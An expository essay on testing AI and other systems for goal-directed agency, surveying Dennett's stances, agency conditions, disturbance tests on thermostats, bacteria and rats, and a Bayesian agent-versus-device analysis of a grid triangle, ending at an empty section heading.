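# Detecting goal-directed agency in AI without assuming humanlike cognition

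## Goal-directed agency and the places where human assumptions enter a test

Goal-directed agency is a system's capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal. People readily attribute it to a mouse that runs toward cheese and to a thermostat that closes a switch when the room gets cold. Philosophers and biologists have long asked whether the goal explains anything that a description of nerves or wiring would leave out. The question also has practical importance for AI research. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) warn in *Discovering Agents* that a system that pursues goals competently can become dangerous in conditions its designers did not anticipate, and they want tools that find such systems.

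*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found no widely accepted definition of "agent". OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic stresses that a language model directs its own process and tool use. A product could meet either description without anyone having shown that a goal explains what it does. A more careful vocabulary starts with the *system*, which is whatever an investigator is testing, before anyone has decided whether it is an agent. *Goal-directedness* is the degree to which the system's behaviour is organised around bringing about some outcome. An *agent* is a system that has a boundary and acts on its surroundings in pursuit of a goal.

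### The basic terms, on a small example

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a mouse that starts in the middle of a small grid. Cheese is equally likely to be on its left or right. The mouse sees where the cheese is and moves either toward it or away from it.

A *policy* is the rule, possibly random, that maps a system's inputs to its actions. A *utility function* assigns numbers to outcomes to represent a candidate goal, here +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. If this mouse goes toward the cheese eight times in ten, its expected utility is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6, compared with 0 for a mouse that moves at random.

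A *causal model* is a graph of variables and arrows that shows what would change if someone set a variable from outside. A model of the mouse needs three variables: the position of the cheese (S), the movement (D) and whether the mouse gets the cheese (T). Arrows run from S to D and from both S and D to T, so the probability of any complete episode is P(S) × P(D | S) × P(T | S, D). An *intervention* is a deliberate change to part of the system or its surroundings, made to see what else changes. If an experimenter pushes the mouse to the right whatever it sees, P(D | S) drops out and the other two factors stay unchanged. The mouse's success rate falls from 80 to 50 per cent, and this fall measures the contribution of the arrow from S to D. It does not by itself establish that the mouse has a goal, since a fixed reflex would give the same figures.

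Researchers commonly model tasks with many steps as a *Markov decision process*, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for what happens, and a table of probabilities for the next state. Those probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The process is "partially observable" if the agent cannot observe the full state, as when a mouse on a grid can smell which way the cheese lies but does not know which square it is on.

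### Dennett's three stances

In *Intentional Systems* (1971), the philosopher Daniel Dennett asked how a person might predict a chess computer's moves. Someone who takes the *physical stance* works from the machine's actual physical state and the laws of nature. This would succeed in principle, and it is the only way to predict a malfunction, but there are far too many variables to do it during a game. Someone who takes the *design stance* follows the program and assumes that each part does its job. Dennett thought that by 1971 the best chess programs were already too complex for even their designers to predict this way.

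The remaining option is the *intentional stance*, which treats the machine as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. We predict its move by asking what would be most rational given goals x, y, z, constraints a, b, c and information p, q, r. Dennett called such predictions precarious because they fail if we get any of the goals, constraints or information wrong, or if the machine's design is flawed. He did not claim that the computer really has beliefs. We adopt the stance because it works, and we can drop it at will.

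Dennett also anticipated the charge of anthropomorphism. He imagined a planet whose inhabitants are very unlike people, and argued that a visitor could still predict their behaviour this way. The visitor would carry over only the categories of rationality, perception and action, and the inhabitants might perceive by radar or cosmic radiation. He called this "conceptually innocent anthropomorphizing". His argument relies heavily on natural selection, however. The visitor has to infer a creature's desires and beliefs together, and Dennett bases the inference on three things: the creature's demonstrable needs for survival, the regularities in its behaviour, and the assumption that evolution designed it well. A trained neural network has regularities in its behaviour but no obvious needs, and its training objective may not be a goal of its own.

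When a prediction about a person fails, Dennett observes, we first suppose that the person did not hear, does not know English, or weighs things differently, and only much later doubt that the person is rational. He does not object to this habit, and it is sensible with people because we can usually check such explanations. With a strange machine, the same habit lets a tester keep attributing a favoured goal to it despite almost any evidence.

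In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Jonathan Bennett proposed a stricter standard, the unity condition. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to different sensory inputs, and a physiological account would probably find nothing that all these episodes share and other behaviour lacks. Saying that the animal is looking for food identifies what they have in common. A thermostat closes one switch by one mechanism, so by this standard attributing a goal to it adds very little.

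### Four conditions of agency

Dennett's account starts from an observer who needs a prediction. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) starts from how the system itself is organised, using single cells as its model. It sets three conditions for agency and includes a fourth, adaptation, in its definition of an agent. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) lists all four separately.

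An agent must have a *boundary* that separates it from its surroundings. A gas in a container has no boundary of its own, because the container supplies it. An agent must also be the *source of its action*. A kitten being warmed by its mother doesn't meet this condition, even though it gets what it needs, because the mother is doing the warming. An agent must have a *goal*, or norm, by which its activity can succeed or fail. The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease originate in that person but serve no goal. Finally, an agent must *adapt*, changing how it interacts with its environment to serve its goal. A bacterium that swims toward food meets all four conditions.

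The source of action proved the hardest to pin down. Energy is a poor guide, since a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work. Statistical influence is not much better, because a person diving off a cliff and a person falling off it look nearly the same in the air. Barandiaran and colleagues settled on control over the terms of the interaction:

dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)
dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)
Δp = H_T(S), where p belongs to Q

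S is the state of the system, E is the state of the environment, and Q is the set of conditions under which they affect each other. The first two equations are symmetrical, but the third is not, because the system changes one of the conditions, p, during some interval T. The diver's muscles change the condition from standing on rock to free fall, and gravity then pulls the diver down.

Barandiaran and colleagues also require that the goal come from what the system must do to keep itself going. They do not restrict agency to living things, but this requirement excludes a thermostat, whose target temperature a person chose. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) relaxes the requirement so that a system must choose its means independently but need not choose its ends. The thermostat still fails to qualify, because it cannot change its behaviour when the relation between its actions and their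 results changes. Abel and colleagues argue that whether a system meets each of the four conditions depends on the observer's prior choices, or *frame*.

### Agency in degrees

If a thermostat falls just short of one definition of agency and well short of another, a yes-or-no verdict may be the wrong goal. Leonard Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* proposes five dimensions of agency, each a matter of degree. Goal-directedness, in its minimal form, means seeking out or maintaining some state despite disturbance. Bacteria and chess engines have it, but a pocket calculator doesn't because there is no state it keeps returning to. Autonomy is the ability to start behaving without prompting and, at higher levels, to rely more on learning than on built-in knowledge. Efficacy is the ability to affect the world without a helper. A language model that only outputs text lacks it until someone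 connects it to tools. The other two dimensions are planning over time and intentionality, by which Dung means acting for reasons.

On Dung's account, a system's agency is a profile of scores, one for each dimension of agency. One system is more of an agent overall than another only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. If each system scores higher than the other on some dimension, neither is more of an agent overall.

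Some of the dimensions rely on the human model more than others. Dung warns against requiring a machine's beliefs to match human ones exactly, and instead requires informational states that the system can combine flexibly and revise on new evidence. But his sufficient condition for intentionality adds the ability to reflect on one's reasons and endorse or reject them, and his only examples of beings with this ability are humans and "perhaps intelligent animals". He leaves open whether a system could own its reasons in some other way.

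### A test modelled on human intent

Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, start from the human model. Their Functional Intentionality Test (FIT) is meant to help developers and regulators decide how closely to supervise an AI system. Courts cannot look into a defendant's mind, so they infer intent from conduct, patterns and context. Stanford Law School's *The Functional Intentionality Test (FIT)* presents the project as extending that logic to machine learning. Chiappetta and Mahari drew the test's five dimensions from American case law and the philosophy of intention, and evaluators score each from 0 to 4.

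| Dimension | What evaluators look for | Score of 0 | Score of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | An objective that survives distraction and attempts at redirection | Purely reactive behaviour | Robust pursuit that carries over to new contexts |
| Foresight | Anticipation of consequences | None | Reliable forecasts across several possible futures |
| Volition | Subtasks begun without instruction | Action only on a prompt | Sustained self-direction |
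| Temporal commitment | Plans that outlast interruption | Immediate abandonment | Persistence under heavy or hostile disturbance |
| Coherence | Agreement between steps, explanations and actions | Contradictory reasoning | Consistency across contexts |

The overall score is the average, (P + F + V + T + C) / 5. A score below 1.0 is level 0. Level 1 starts at 1.0, level 2 at 2.0, level 3 at 3.0 and level 4 at 3.6. Chiappetta and Mahari illustrate this with a hypothetical assistant that drafts contracts, revises them without being asked and keeps to its aims over several rounds. They score it at about 3.0, which is level 3, and suggest that a lawyer should approve the contracts' key clauses.

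One point on one dimension moves the average by 0.2, so a rater who scored the assistant's foresight one point lower would get 2.8 and place it at level 2. This sensitivity matters because nobody has yet validated the test, and its designers leave agreement between raters to future work. The average also hides differences between dimensions. A system with scores of 4, 4, 0, 4 and 3, which never starts anything by itself, gets the same 3.0 as one that scores 3 on every dimension. A single figure may do little harm when describing people, because purpose, foresight and initiative tend to occur together in them, but Chiappetta and Mahari themselves point out that a software designer can add memory without adding initiative.

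FIT is intended for reinforcement-learning agents as well as language models, and it requires only observable behaviour. Yet the second-lowest score for purpose describes a system that can restate its goals, and the tasks for coherence compare stated rationales with actions. A robot-arm controller states no rationale, so an evaluator would have to leave out that part of the test or count the missing rationale as incoherence. This matters little in a tool for supervising legal assistants, which do explain themselves, but it becomes a serious fault if evaluators treat a low score as evidence that a system has no goals.

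### Five places where human assumptions enter

A *human assumption* is a premise of a test that is plausible for people but that nobody has established for the system being tested. FIT's human assumptions are easy to see. Tests that use more mathematics and fewer words can have them too, and the risk is greatest when a system has an *unfamiliar architecture*, meaning that its parts, signals or timescales do not map onto human perception, belief, planning and action. Human assumptions can enter a test in five places.

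1. The boundary and the list of actions. Someone has to decide which parts belong to the system and which of its changes count as things it does. A person arrives with a skin and limbs, but in a learning program, as Abel and colleagues note, the random-number generator can sit on either side of the line. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, raise the case of several simple agents that form a collective agent with goals of its own.

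2. The vocabulary of candidate goals. An investigator can test only for goals that he or she has thought to write down, usually in terms that people find natural. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, ask whether the mouse is after this piece of cheese, any cheese or an end to its hunger, and whether cheese tomorrow would do.

3. What the system knows. A goal yields a prediction only together with some view of the information the system has, and observers tend to fill in their own. We see the bacterium *E. coli* travel up a slope of food concentration; according to Barandiaran and colleagues, the bacterium registers only a series of rises and falls, with no access to its own movement through space.

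4. How the system errs. No real system always takes the best action, so a test needs a model of mistakes, and a system that fails in some other way may look aimless. Take three options worth 10, 9 and 0. Under the Boltzmann model in MacDermott and colleagues' measure, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × utility), where β stands for the degree of rationality; with β = 1 the system picks the 9 about 27 per cent of the time and the 0 almost never. Under the "ε-greedy" model, which Orseau and colleagues used in 2018, the system usually takes the best option and otherwise picks at random, so the 9 and the 0 are equally common mistakes.

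5. The channel through which an investigator informs or questions the system. Many tests require that the system learn of some change, or answer a question about it, and with people a sentence is enough. Kenton and colleagues remark on how easily one can tell a human that actions now have different consequences. Nobody can tell a thermostat that its heater has become a cooler. When a system without language carries on as before, it may have no goal, or the news may never have reached it in a form it could use.

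## Thermostats, bacteria and rats: testing for a goal by disturbing it

The oldest tests for a goal work without telling the system anything. An experimenter pushes the system off course, or changes what its actions lead to, and watches what it does next. Engineers and biologists designed these tests for machines and animals, neither of which can report a goal.

### Purpose as feedback

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) defined purpose in a way that covers both. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, their paper grew out of wartime work on a device for predicting where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. They called behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed at a final condition, in which the object reaches a definite relation to some other object or event. A target-seeking torpedo qualifies,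 but a clock doesn't, because its hands move in an orderly way but toward no final condition.

The torpedo works by *negative feedback*: the gap between its course and the target controls the rudder, and the rudder's movement shrinks the gap. Some purposeful behaviour uses such signals only before it starts. A snake strikes at a frog too quickly for its eyes to correct the movement, so an experimenter would see it adjust if the frog were moved shortly before the strike, but not during it. Feedback can also overcorrect. A patient with damage to the cerebellum who lifts a glass of water may swing it more and more widely as it nears the mouth, and spill it. An observer who counted only successes would miss the purpose in that movement.

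Rosenblueth and his co-authors admitted that "may be interpreted" is vague. They defended the concept of purpose by appealing to human experience. When we reach for a glass, we choose the purpose, and the muscle contractions follow automatically. Their definition also has trouble with goals that do not exist. *Operationalizing Goal Directedness* (Lee and McShea, 2020) recounts Israel Scheffler's objection that people have searched for the Holy Grail, yet no signal from it could have guided them.

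### The test for the controlled variable

William Powers, an American theorist of behaviour, turned the idea of feedback into an experimental procedure. A *controlled variable* is a quantity that a system keeps close to some value even when outside forces push it away. In Powers's 1973 diagram, which Richard Marken adapts in *The Study of Living Control Systems*, a dashed line encloses the system and everything outside it is environment. For an animal, the line runs around the nervous system, so even the animal's muscles count as environment.

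The test goes as follows.

1. Guess a variable that the system may be controlling.
2. Work out how far some disturbance would move that variable if the system did nothing.
3. Apply the disturbance and measure how far the variable actually moves.
4. If it moves much less than expected, find what opposed the disturbance and check that the opposition comes from the system.
5. Stop the system from sensing the variable. The opposition should disappear.

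If any step fails, the tester changes the guess and starts again.

Suppose the guess is that a thermostat controls the temperature of a room. With the heater's output unchanged, an open window should cool the room by 6 degrees. The tester opens the window, waits, and finds that the room has cooled by 0.5. Something has cancelled 5.5 of the 6 degrees, or about 92 per cent of the disturbance. A simple model gives the strength of the correction. Let d be the change that the window alone would cause and v the actual change, and suppose that the heater adds k degrees of warming for every degree of error that remains:

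v = d − kv, so v = d / (1 + k)

With d = −6 and v = −0.5, k is 11. If k were 0, the room would cool by the full 6 degrees.

The last two steps guard against mistaking other systems for goal-directed ones. An unheated room with thick stone walls might also lose only half a degree in ten minutes, though it would be cold by evening. If the heater is keeping the room warm, its output must rise when the window opens. The tester can then put the thermostat's sensor in a separate box kept at 20 degrees. The heater should stop responding to the window, and the room should lose the full 6 degrees. To refine the guess about the goal, the tester can put a candle under the sensor. The heater shuts off while the rest of the room gets colder, which shows that the thermostat directly controls the temperature at the sensor and only indirectly controls the room's.

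A ball in a bowl is the standard counterexample to behavioural definitions of purpose, since it rolls back to the bottom whenever someone pushes it. It fails this test if the tester does step 2 properly, because each push moves the ball exactly as far as the tester would predict from gravity and the slope of the bowl.

### What does a bacterium control?

*E. coli* swims in straight runs, separated by tumbles that point it in a new random direction. Its runs get longer when the concentration of an attractive chemical is rising. To test whether the cell controls the concentration around it, an experimenter can add attractant evenly throughout the dish. The cells tumble less at first, but within minutes their tumbling rate and the internal signal that sets it return to their old values, even though the attractant is still there. The cells are therefore not holding the concentration at any particular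 level.

A better guess is that the cell acts to keep the concentration rising. When a tumble points the cell down the gradient, the concentration falls and the cell soon tumbles again. Over many runs, this cancels much of the effect of bad turns. Cells without the receptor for the chemical make runs of the same length in every direction and do not climb, so the opposition to bad turns disappears, as step 5 requires. A normal cell keeps moving up the slope as long as there is one, rather than holding anything constant, so no target value describes its behavior as well.

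In the experiment that Lee and McShea analysed, *E. coli* moved toward a chemical that it cannot metabolise. Most people would say that the bacterium is looking for food, which may explain why evolution favoured the behaviour, but the cell responds to a signal that normally accompanies food.

### Persistence and plasticity

Lee and McShea used these bacteria to measure two properties that philosophers had long associated with goals. *Persistence* is the tendency to move back toward the goal after a disturbance. *Plasticity* is the ability to reach the goal from different starting distances without taking a much longer route than necessary. The measure of persistence is

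P = (G/N − R) / (1 − R)

where N is the number of moves, G is the number that bring the system closer to the goal, and R is the share that would do so by chance. R depends on the space. In the open it is 0.5, but in the corner of a grid every available move may lead toward the goal. R is then 1 and persistence is undefined.

The bacteria swam in a narrow channel with a steady gradient, and Lee and McShea classified each half-second of movement as toward or away from the high end. Persistence was about 0.04 along most of the channel, which with R = 0.5 means that about 52 moves in 100 went the right way. An observer who watched one cell for a few seconds could not tell it from a cell moving at random.

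Lee and McShea measured plasticity by plotting path length against starting distance from the goal and taking Q = 1/S, where S is the slope of the best-fitting line. A system that always goes straight to its goal has a slope and plasticity of 1. The bacteria scored 0.714 for a finishing line that Lee and McShea chose arbitrarily, and 0.502 for another farther up the gradient.

Lee and McShea also tested a person, who searched with one fingertip for a heat source hidden under a metal plate. Over 40 runs, the person's plasticity was 0.176, well below the bacteria's, but their persistence at moderate distances was much higher than the bacteria's, ranging from 0.08 to 0.47. Lee and McShea conclude that the two properties are partly independent. They do not rank the species because the two setups were so different.

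The low human score for plasticity illustrates a general difficulty with rating behaviour against a goal whose location the experimenter knows but the searcher doesn't. The person could feel the heat only within about four grid steps, or ten centimetres, of the source. Farther out, the finger moved at random or swept unexplored parts of the plate. A systematic sweep is a sensible way to search, but it makes the path long, and any step away from the source counts as a bad one. Lee and McShea do not offer the scores as a way to identify goal-directed systems. Someone has to specify the goal first, and a ball in a bowl would score well.

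### Goals and habits in rats

A thermostat passes Powers's test even though nothing in it represents how its heater affects the room. Psychologists who study animals usually mean something more demanding by "goal-directed", and the philosopher Samir Okasha treats the two uses as belonging to separate debates. For these psychologists, an action is goal-directed if it depends on what the animal has learned about the action's outcome and on how much the animal values that outcome now. A *habit* is a response that a situation triggers however much the animal currently values the outcome.

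*Outcome devaluation* tests whether behavior is goal-directed or habitual. A rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then makes the food less attractive. *Predictive representations* (2024) explains that the rat should stop pressing if its behavior is goal-directed, because the food has lost its value, but should continue if the behavior is habitual.

*Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes an experiment that Adams and Dickinson reported in 1981. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets. One group then repeatedly ate the pellets and received an injection of lithium chloride, which made them ill. A control group received the same pellets and injections, but at separate times. When the rats returned to the lever, the first group pressed it less than the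 control group did.

The argument depends on the fact that the lever delivered no pellets during this final test. If it had, a rat could have learned during the test that pressing now led to something unpleasant. Without pellets, the rat had to combine two things it had learned separately: that the lever produces pellets, and that the pellets are bad.

Even so, a rat that keeps pressing may have a goal. Balleine and Dickinson found in the early 1990s that after a single illness, rats reduced their lever pressing only if they had tasted the sucrose again before the test. They seem not to have discovered until then that they disliked it. In the 2005 experiments, sixteen thirsty rats learned to pull a chain and press a lever, in one order or the other, and earned sucrose solution in a single session. Half received lithium chloride immediately afterwards and half six hours later, too late to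 affect the value of the sucrose. The two groups had worked at similar rates (5.8 first actions and 6.9 second actions a minute in the immediate group, and 5.5 and 6.5 in the delayed group). In the next day's test without sucrose, the immediate group performed fewer second actions than the delayed group but just as many first actions.

In a second experiment, all the rats became ill and half of them then tasted the sucrose again. Tasting it again reduced the first action but had no effect on the second. Balleine and colleagues conclude that a reward directly affects the action next to it, while the earlier action depends on the value the rat learned from experience. A tester who measured only the first action after one illness would have called it a habit, while one who measured only the second would have seen a quick drop and might have attributed it to the wrong process.

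*Contingency degradation* changes the link between action and outcome without changing the food. Suppose that in any given second a pellet arrives with probability 0.05 if the rat presses and never if it doesn't. The experimenter then starts giving free pellets with probability 0.05 in the seconds without a press. Pressing still leads to pellets as often as before, but it no longer makes them more likely. *Navigation through the complex world* (2023) counts behaviour as goal-directed if it changes after either kind of intervention. Kenton and colleagues base their causal definition of an agent on a similar idea, adaptation to changed consequences. Because the rat still receives pellets during degradation, a slow decline in pressing could also be due to new trial-and-error learning.

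The amount of training changes the result. *Dopamine role in learning and action inference* discusses an experiment in which devaluation affected rats' first responses differently after 120 rewards than after 360. Moderately trained animals usually press less for a devalued food, while heavily trained ones keep pressing, and *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* lists replications in both animals and humans. The same rat can therefore pass the test one week and fail it some weeks later, even though the lever and food haven't changed. Because the result applies to a particular action at a particular stage of training, it is risky to conclude from one failure that a system has no goals.

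### Devaluation tests on artificial systems

Han, Doya and colleagues (2024) ran the same test on an artificial learner in *Synergizing habits and goals with variational Bayes*. Their simulated robot navigates by sight and chooses its actions by combining two signals. The habitual signal depends only on what the robot has observed, while the goal-directed signal also depends on an image of the desired outcome. The robot weights each signal by the inverse of its variance (1/σ²), so the more certain one has more influence. If both variances are 1, each signal contributes half, but if practice reduces the habitual signal's variance to 0.25, its share rises to 80 per cent. The researchers gave the robot devaluation tests after between 40,000 and 320,000 training steps and found that, as in rats, its behaviour was more goal-directed after less training. They had built habitual and goal-directed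 pathways into the network, so the result shows that the test can detect a shift between the two, but not whether an ordinary network would develop such pathways by itself.

Researchers can also run controls on software that they can't run on a rat. *A single reinforcement learning model to unify habit formation and Pavlovian-instrumental interaction* reports simulated tests after 1 to 40 training sessions, in which the outcome's value changed from 1 to −1. In one version, all learning stopped after training, so any difference between the devalued and control conditions had to come from what the model had already learned.

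A language model that reads that its reward is now worthless, and then stops working for it, may simply be continuing the text in a familiar way. In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, Schulz and Scheuber (2026) distinguish changes an experimenter causes by describing them from changes caused by the outcomes of the machine's own actions. They audited 43 studies that apply psychiatric terms to machines or induce comparable states in them, and none had ruled out extrapolation from the training text. They also set out a devaluation test for AI agents that compares brief with long training.

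The procedure with rats suggests how to avoid the problem. The rat learns that the pellets are bad by eating them away from the lever. An AI agent could likewise encounter the spoiled reward in a separate task, without being told about the change, and then return to the original task with no feedback. An identical copy of the agent that never encountered the spoiled reward would be a better control than the second group of rats is in the animal experiment.

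### Sorting algorithms that seem to wait

A system can behave as if it had a goal without containing anything that stands for one. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence*, a paper for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, proposes intervention tests to distinguish the appearance of a goal from mechanisms that "genuinely store and stabilise goal information". A thermostat shows what this distinction could mean. If someone turns its dial from 20 to 17 degrees, the room settles at 17, and the thermostat counteracts heat lost through an open window. The dial therefore stores the goal, but it stays wherever someone leaves it, so the thermostat does nothing to stabilise the goal. A ball in a bowl has no dial, and one can change where it comes to rest only by changing or tilting the bowl.

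Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024), in *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, looked for goals in simple algorithms that put a list of numbers in order. They use "goal" to mean only an end state that a system can often reach despite obstacles. In "bubble sort", for example, neighbouring numbers swap places if they are in the wrong order. They rewrote three such algorithms so that each number, or "cell", follows the rule by itself, and they made some cells defective so that they would not move on command.

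The arrays do well by that standard. With one, two and three defective cells that other cells could still move, the rewritten bubble sort finished with an average of 0, 0.8 and 2.64 cells out of order, fewer than the traditional version. The goal can also be located in the comparison rule inside each cell. Arrays that mixed cells sorting upward with cells sorting downward stopped changing when they were between about 38 and 74 per cent sorted.

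Zhang and colleagues' more striking claim is that the arrays show "delayed gratification", moving away from the goal for a while to do better later. They measure this by comparing each temporary loss of order with the gain that follows. For the rewritten bubble sort, the measure averaged 0.24 with no defective cells and rose to 0.29, 0.32 and 0.37 with one, two and three. They argue that this increase shows backtracking in response to obstacles, though a random walk also moves backward at times.

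The cells' behavior doesn't justify the term "delayed gratification." A person who delays gratification passes up a smaller reward now to get a larger one later. No cell in the array does this, since each makes the swap its rule specifies as soon as it can. The loss and recovery appear only in a score for the whole array, which no cell computes. More obstacles produce more detours in many systems that have no goal; a river with more boulders flows sideways more often. The traditional versions of bubble and insertion sort, which have one central controller, showed the same rising trend, and selection sort showed no clear trend in either version.

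Each cell in the array compares itself with a neighbour before it moves, and this comparison provides a small error signal of the kind Rosenblueth and his colleagues had in mind. Many such local corrections are enough to explain why the array ends up in order. Zhang and colleagues describe the cells' algorithms as having no feedback, and in *Karl Friston, Adam Goldstein and Michael Levin discuss active inference and algorithms* Levin stresses that no code checks whether a step has worked, but this is true only of the array's overall progress.

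Cells following the same algorithm also tended to cluster during sorting, although no cell can detect which algorithm another is using. In mixtures of bubble and selection sort, the share of neighbours of the same type peaked at 0.72, against 0.65 in a control where both types followed the same rule. Zhang and colleagues write of cells "preferring to associate with their 'kin'", but they also offer a plainer explanation. Selection sort is much faster, taking about 1,100 swaps to bubble sort's 2,450 or so, so its cells reach their places first and sit together until the others catch up. To show that clustering is a goal, an experimenter would have to break up a cluster halfway through and see whether it re-forms. When every number is different, sorting itself breaks up the clusters, and the share always falls back to 0.5.

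Zhang and colleagues defend their approach on practical grounds, arguing that people who treat a capable system as a dumb machine may overlook what it can do. Their experiments with defective cells did reveal behaviour that no one had thought to look for in a very familiar program. But they did not test whether a psychological term applied to that behaviour.

### What a disturbance test needs

None of these procedures requires the system to understand language, so they are unusually well suited to unfamiliar architectures. But the tester must guess which variable to watch. A room has only a few candidates, while a neural network has millions of internal quantities and an open-ended list of outside effects. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they examined only one unplanned behaviour, clustering, and may have missed others.

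The tester also needs a disturbance that the system can sense and has some means of countering, and must know what would have happened without any response. For a room with a thermostat, the tester can work this out from physics. For a program, the tester can run a second copy with its outputs disconnected and see how far the disturbance moves the variable. A devaluation test also requires a way to change what an outcome is worth to the system, which is easy with a hungry rat, but it is unclear how to do this with a network whose training has ended.

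Timing is the easiest requirement to get wrong. A thermostat may take an hour to show a correction, and a test on a bacterium gives opposite results one second and ten minutes after the attractant arrives. An experimenter who doesn't know how fast a system works should repeat the disturbance over a wide range of durations before concluding that the system doesn't correct for it.

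## A moving triangle: comparing an agent explanation with a mechanical one

An observer who cannot disturb a system can still watch it and ask what kind of description best predicts its behaviour. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) built formal counterparts of Dennett's physical and intentional stances and used Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that a system is an agent from that behaviour alone.

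The test case is a triangle on a grid with walls and four balloons (red, green, blue and magenta). The triangle can move up, down, left or right unless a wall is in the way. The experimenter sets its path, so nothing inside the triangle chooses the moves, and the calculation evaluates that path.

### The two hypotheses

A *device* is a rule that maps inputs directly to outputs. The triangle's input is what it finds in the square in front of it, which can be a wall, nothing, or one of the balloons. The rule can also depend on the triangle's last move. With six possible inputs and four possible last moves, there are 24 contexts. A rule assigns one of four moves to each context, so there are 4²⁴ possible rules, more than 10¹⁴.

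The observer describes an *agent* by its goal, here reaching one particular balloon, and works out the best moves toward that balloon from every square. The agent takes one of these moves, except that with probability ε it makes a mistake, with all mistakes equally likely (an ε-greedy rule).

The observer doesn't know which rule or which goal applies. Each hypothesis is therefore a *mixture*, a weighted average of the probabilities that its members give to the observed moves:

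M_d = Σ w_d × P(moves | inputs, device d)
M_g = Σ w_u × P(moves | inputs, goal u)

The two mixtures start with equal probability, so Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | moves) = M_g / (M_d + M_g)

For the grid, both mixtures have exact formulas. The device mixture is a product with one factor for each context that occurred:

3! × (n_up! × n_down! × n_left! × n_right!) / (n + 3)!

Here n is the number of times the triangle was in that context, and n_up and the others count what it did there. For a single goal, if k of the T moves were best moves, the probability of the whole path is

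B / [(T + 1) × C(T, k)]

C(T, k) is the number of ways to choose k moves out of T. This part of the formula comes from averaging over every error rate from 0 to 1. B is a product with one factor for each step. At a step where b moves were equally good, the factor is 1/b if the triangle took one of them and 1/(4 − b) if it didn't. Each of the four goals has a weight of 1/4.

### Ten steps along a corridor

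Suppose the triangle moves right ten times along a corridor, always with an empty square ahead. One balloon lies farther along and the other three lie behind. Each move is the single best one for reaching the balloon ahead, so if that balloon is the goal, the path has a probability of 1/11. Under each of the other goals, the probability is (1/3)¹⁰/11, about 1.5 in a million, which is small enough to ignore.

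M_g ≈ 1/4 × 1/11 = 1/44 ≈ 0.0227
M_d = 3! × 10! / 13! = 6/1716 ≈ 0.0035
P(agent) ≈ 0.0227 / (0.0227 + 0.0035) ≈ 0.87

If the balloon is instead up a side passage that the triangle runs past after five steps, the last five moves become mistakes, and the probability of the path given that goal falls to (1/3)⁵ / (11 × 252), about 1.5 in a million. The other three goals now matter just as much, but even with all four included, the probability of an agent is only about 0.0004. The device mixture gives the path the same probability as before, because the triangle made the same ten moves in the same context.

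The layout of the grid matters as much as the triangle's efficiency. If the balloon lies diagonally across an open room, two moves are equally good at each step, and the agent hypothesis assigns them equal probability. Ten moves to the right then get a factor of (1/2)¹⁰, and the probability of an agent is below 1 per cent even though every move was optimal. In a winding corridor, the ten moves might instead fall into five contexts, with the same move both times in each. The device mixture then assigns them a probability of only (1/10)⁵, because the response to each context has to be learned separately, and the probability of an agent exceeds 0.999.

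### What the calculation found

*Agents and Devices* reports its results as negative log-likelihoods, −ln M. A lower number means a better prediction, and a difference of 1 means that one mixture gave the path about 2.7 times as much probability as the other.

| Path | Device | Agent | Probability of agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | below 0.001 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 0.999 |
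| To the blue balloon in 66 steps (shortest route 36) | 83.53 | 72.04 | above 0.999 |
| Following walls | 26.09 | 43.33 | below 0.001 |
| Changing balloons midway, with goal-switching | 64.49 | 30.30 | above 0.999 |
| 100 random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 | 0.08 |

The path to the blue balloon shows that the test tolerates a lot of inefficiency. Orseau and colleagues explain that the difficulty of reaching the balloon makes up for the detours.

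For the random path, a model that gave each move a probability of 1/4 would score 100 × ln 4 ≈ 138.6, better than either mixture. The final column still shows a 92 per cent probability of a device, because the calculation assumes that one of the two mixtures is correct. That column therefore needs to be read alongside the likelihoods, which show whether either mixture fits the path well.

On the fifth path, the triangle heads for one balloon, turns away before reaching it and goes to another. An agent with one fixed goal would have made many mistakes on this path, and the agent score without switching is 92.14, far worse than the device's. Orseau and colleagues therefore let the goal change at step t with probability 1/(t + 1). If the goal never changes, this worsens the agent score by at most ln(t + 1), or about 4.1 after 60 steps. Here it improves the score by almost 62, making it better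 than the device's. They took the idea from psychological work by Baker and colleagues, who noted that people often change goals partway through a path.

The wall-following result depends on which goals were listed. Orseau and colleagues remark that one might want to say the triangle "wants to avoid walls", but that this impression fades once one sees the simple rule behind its movement. But avoiding walls was not among the four goals, so the calculation never compared that goal with the rule.

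The two hypotheses also use different information. The agent hypothesis uses the full map and the triangle's position, while the device rules use information from only one square. A device that could sense the direction of the shortest route to the magenta balloon, much as a bacterium responds to a chemical gradient, would need only one rule, to move in that direction. That rule could predict the second path about as well as the goal does.

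### Stones, thermostats and a Go program

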